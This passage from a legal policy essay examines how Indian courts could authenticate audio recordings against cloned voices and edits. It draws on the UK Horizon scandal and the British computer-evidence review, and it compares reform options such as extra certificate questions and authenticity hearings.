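The House of Lords held in *R v Shephard* (1993) that a store detective who knew how the tills worked could prove that they were reliable. A Post Office manager who sincerely trusted Horizon could have given the same assurance and been wrong. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it blamed the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose Horizon's faults, which no certificate would have corrected.

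Neither the strict rule nor the lax one required the party with the computer to disclose its fault logs. The strict rule let that party vouch for the computer while knowing little about it, and the lax rule did not require it to vouch at all. The loan case has the same imbalance on a small scale. The borrower needs a right to have someone examine the lender's phone, whether or not India keeps its certificate.

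The British government opened a review on 21 January 2025. In Computer Weekly, the justice minister Sarah Sackman warned against "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. PROBabLE Futures wants to move the burden of proving that software is reliable to prosecutors and developers. Stephen Mason, the barrister whose raindrop comparison Ramasubramanian quoted, has campaigned to scrap the presumption. Submissions closed in April 2025. The government that began the review has since left office, and the law does not seem to have changed.

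Even a radical outcome would not affect the lender's clip, because the review concerns criminal cases and, according to EWI's *Call for evidence*, the ministry wants to leave evidence that a device merely captured or recorded out of its scope. This makes sense if the worry is faulty software, but it means that Britain's main review of computer evidence has little to offer on cloned voices.

### What India could change

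The oldest Indian proposal is a set of draft rules that grew out of a 2016 conference of Chief Justices and that the Supreme Court commended in *Arjun Panditrao*. The rules do not seem to have acquired the legal force that Justice Nariman wanted. They would be most useful in police cases, where the same institution seizes, stores and produces a file. In a private loan dispute, they could help by setting out how a district court should store a phone and who may copy it.

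In November 2023, while the BSA was still a Bill, the parliamentary Standing Committee on Home Affairs also recommended a provision requiring investigators to keep electronic evidence in a proper chain of custody. The Act has no such provision, although the hash value in the form partly serves this purpose from the day it is computed. Other official activity has not addressed how recordings are proved. The Kerala High Court's 2025 policy on AI tools, for instance, covers their use by judges and court staff.

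The easiest reform would add a few questions to Part A of the certificate. The signer would state when and how the recording was made, when it was first hashed, whether it is complete, and how it got onto the device named in the certificate. A lender who had cut a recording would then have to admit the cut or sign a specific false statement, and one who had cloned a voice would have to invent details of a call. People who receive a recording from someone else often don't know the answers, so the form would need a "not known" box. Forgers would tick it too, but a judge who saw it ticked would know to ask why.

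Changing the Schedule would probably take an Act of Parliament. A High Court might act sooner by using its power to make rules of civil procedure to require a short affidavit with every recording.

A more ambitious reform would require the Part B expert to examine the recording and report whether it is genuine. If 1 per cent of filed recordings were forged, an expert relying on a detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine clips would flag eleven genuine recordings for every forged one. The expert could do better by also examining phones, but that would raise the price for everyone, including the great majority whose opponents never dispute the recording.

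The alternative is a separate hearing on authenticity, held only when the alleged speaker denies the recording on oath and gives particulars. The judge would order the lender to hand over the phone, get the phone company's record, appoint an expert if this cheaper evidence left real doubt, and rule before the rest of the trial. The main objection is that this could cause delay. In *Bipin Shantilal Panchal v. State of Gujarat* (2001), the Supreme Court told trial judges to note most objections to evidence and decide them at the end, because stopping for each one dragged out trials. The Court has since softened that instruction. In a suit that depends on one clip, an early ruling could shorten the case, since the losing side would have little left to argue.

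### The options side by side

| Rule | Cost to poor litigants | Delay | Protection against fakes | Protection of genuine evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 63 form as it stands | Expert's fee every time | Small, if private experts may sign | Weak | Excludes copies that lack a certificate |
| Optional hash certificate, as in Rule 902(14) | Low | Small | Weak | Strong |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Low until the challenger makes his showing | Only in some disputes | Fair, but only for AI fakes | Strong against bare denials |
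| Lawyer's duty, as in Louisiana | Perhaps higher fees | Small | Fair, if there is a lawyer | Some clients may be turned away |
| British presumption | High for whoever challenges the computer | Small | Very weak | Strong |
| Extra questions in Part A | Almost nothing | Small | Fair against cuts and careless lies | Strong, with a "not known" box |
| Forensic examination of every recording | High | Long | Fair | Poor, because of false alarms |
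| Hearing after a sworn, specific denial | High unless the state pays | Weeks or months | Good, if the phone survives | Good |

Extra questions on the form would work well with a hearing on demand, because the answers would give the borrower something definite to deny. Together they would also concentrate the expense on disputed recordings. If Parliament also made the hash certificate optional, most litigants would pay less than they do now. But a borrower on a small income cannot pay for an expert at the hearing, and a hearing that only the richer side can use might be worse than none. This reform therefore depends on the kind of state-funded help that the petition in the Delhi High Court seeks.

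Rules that apply only when a party challenges a recording would not protect a borrower who never received the summons. In an undefended suit, only the questions on the certificate form and the judge's own inquiries could prevent a decree for five lakh rupees based on an admission in a cloned voice. The judge could ask for the phone company's record of the call before signing the decree.
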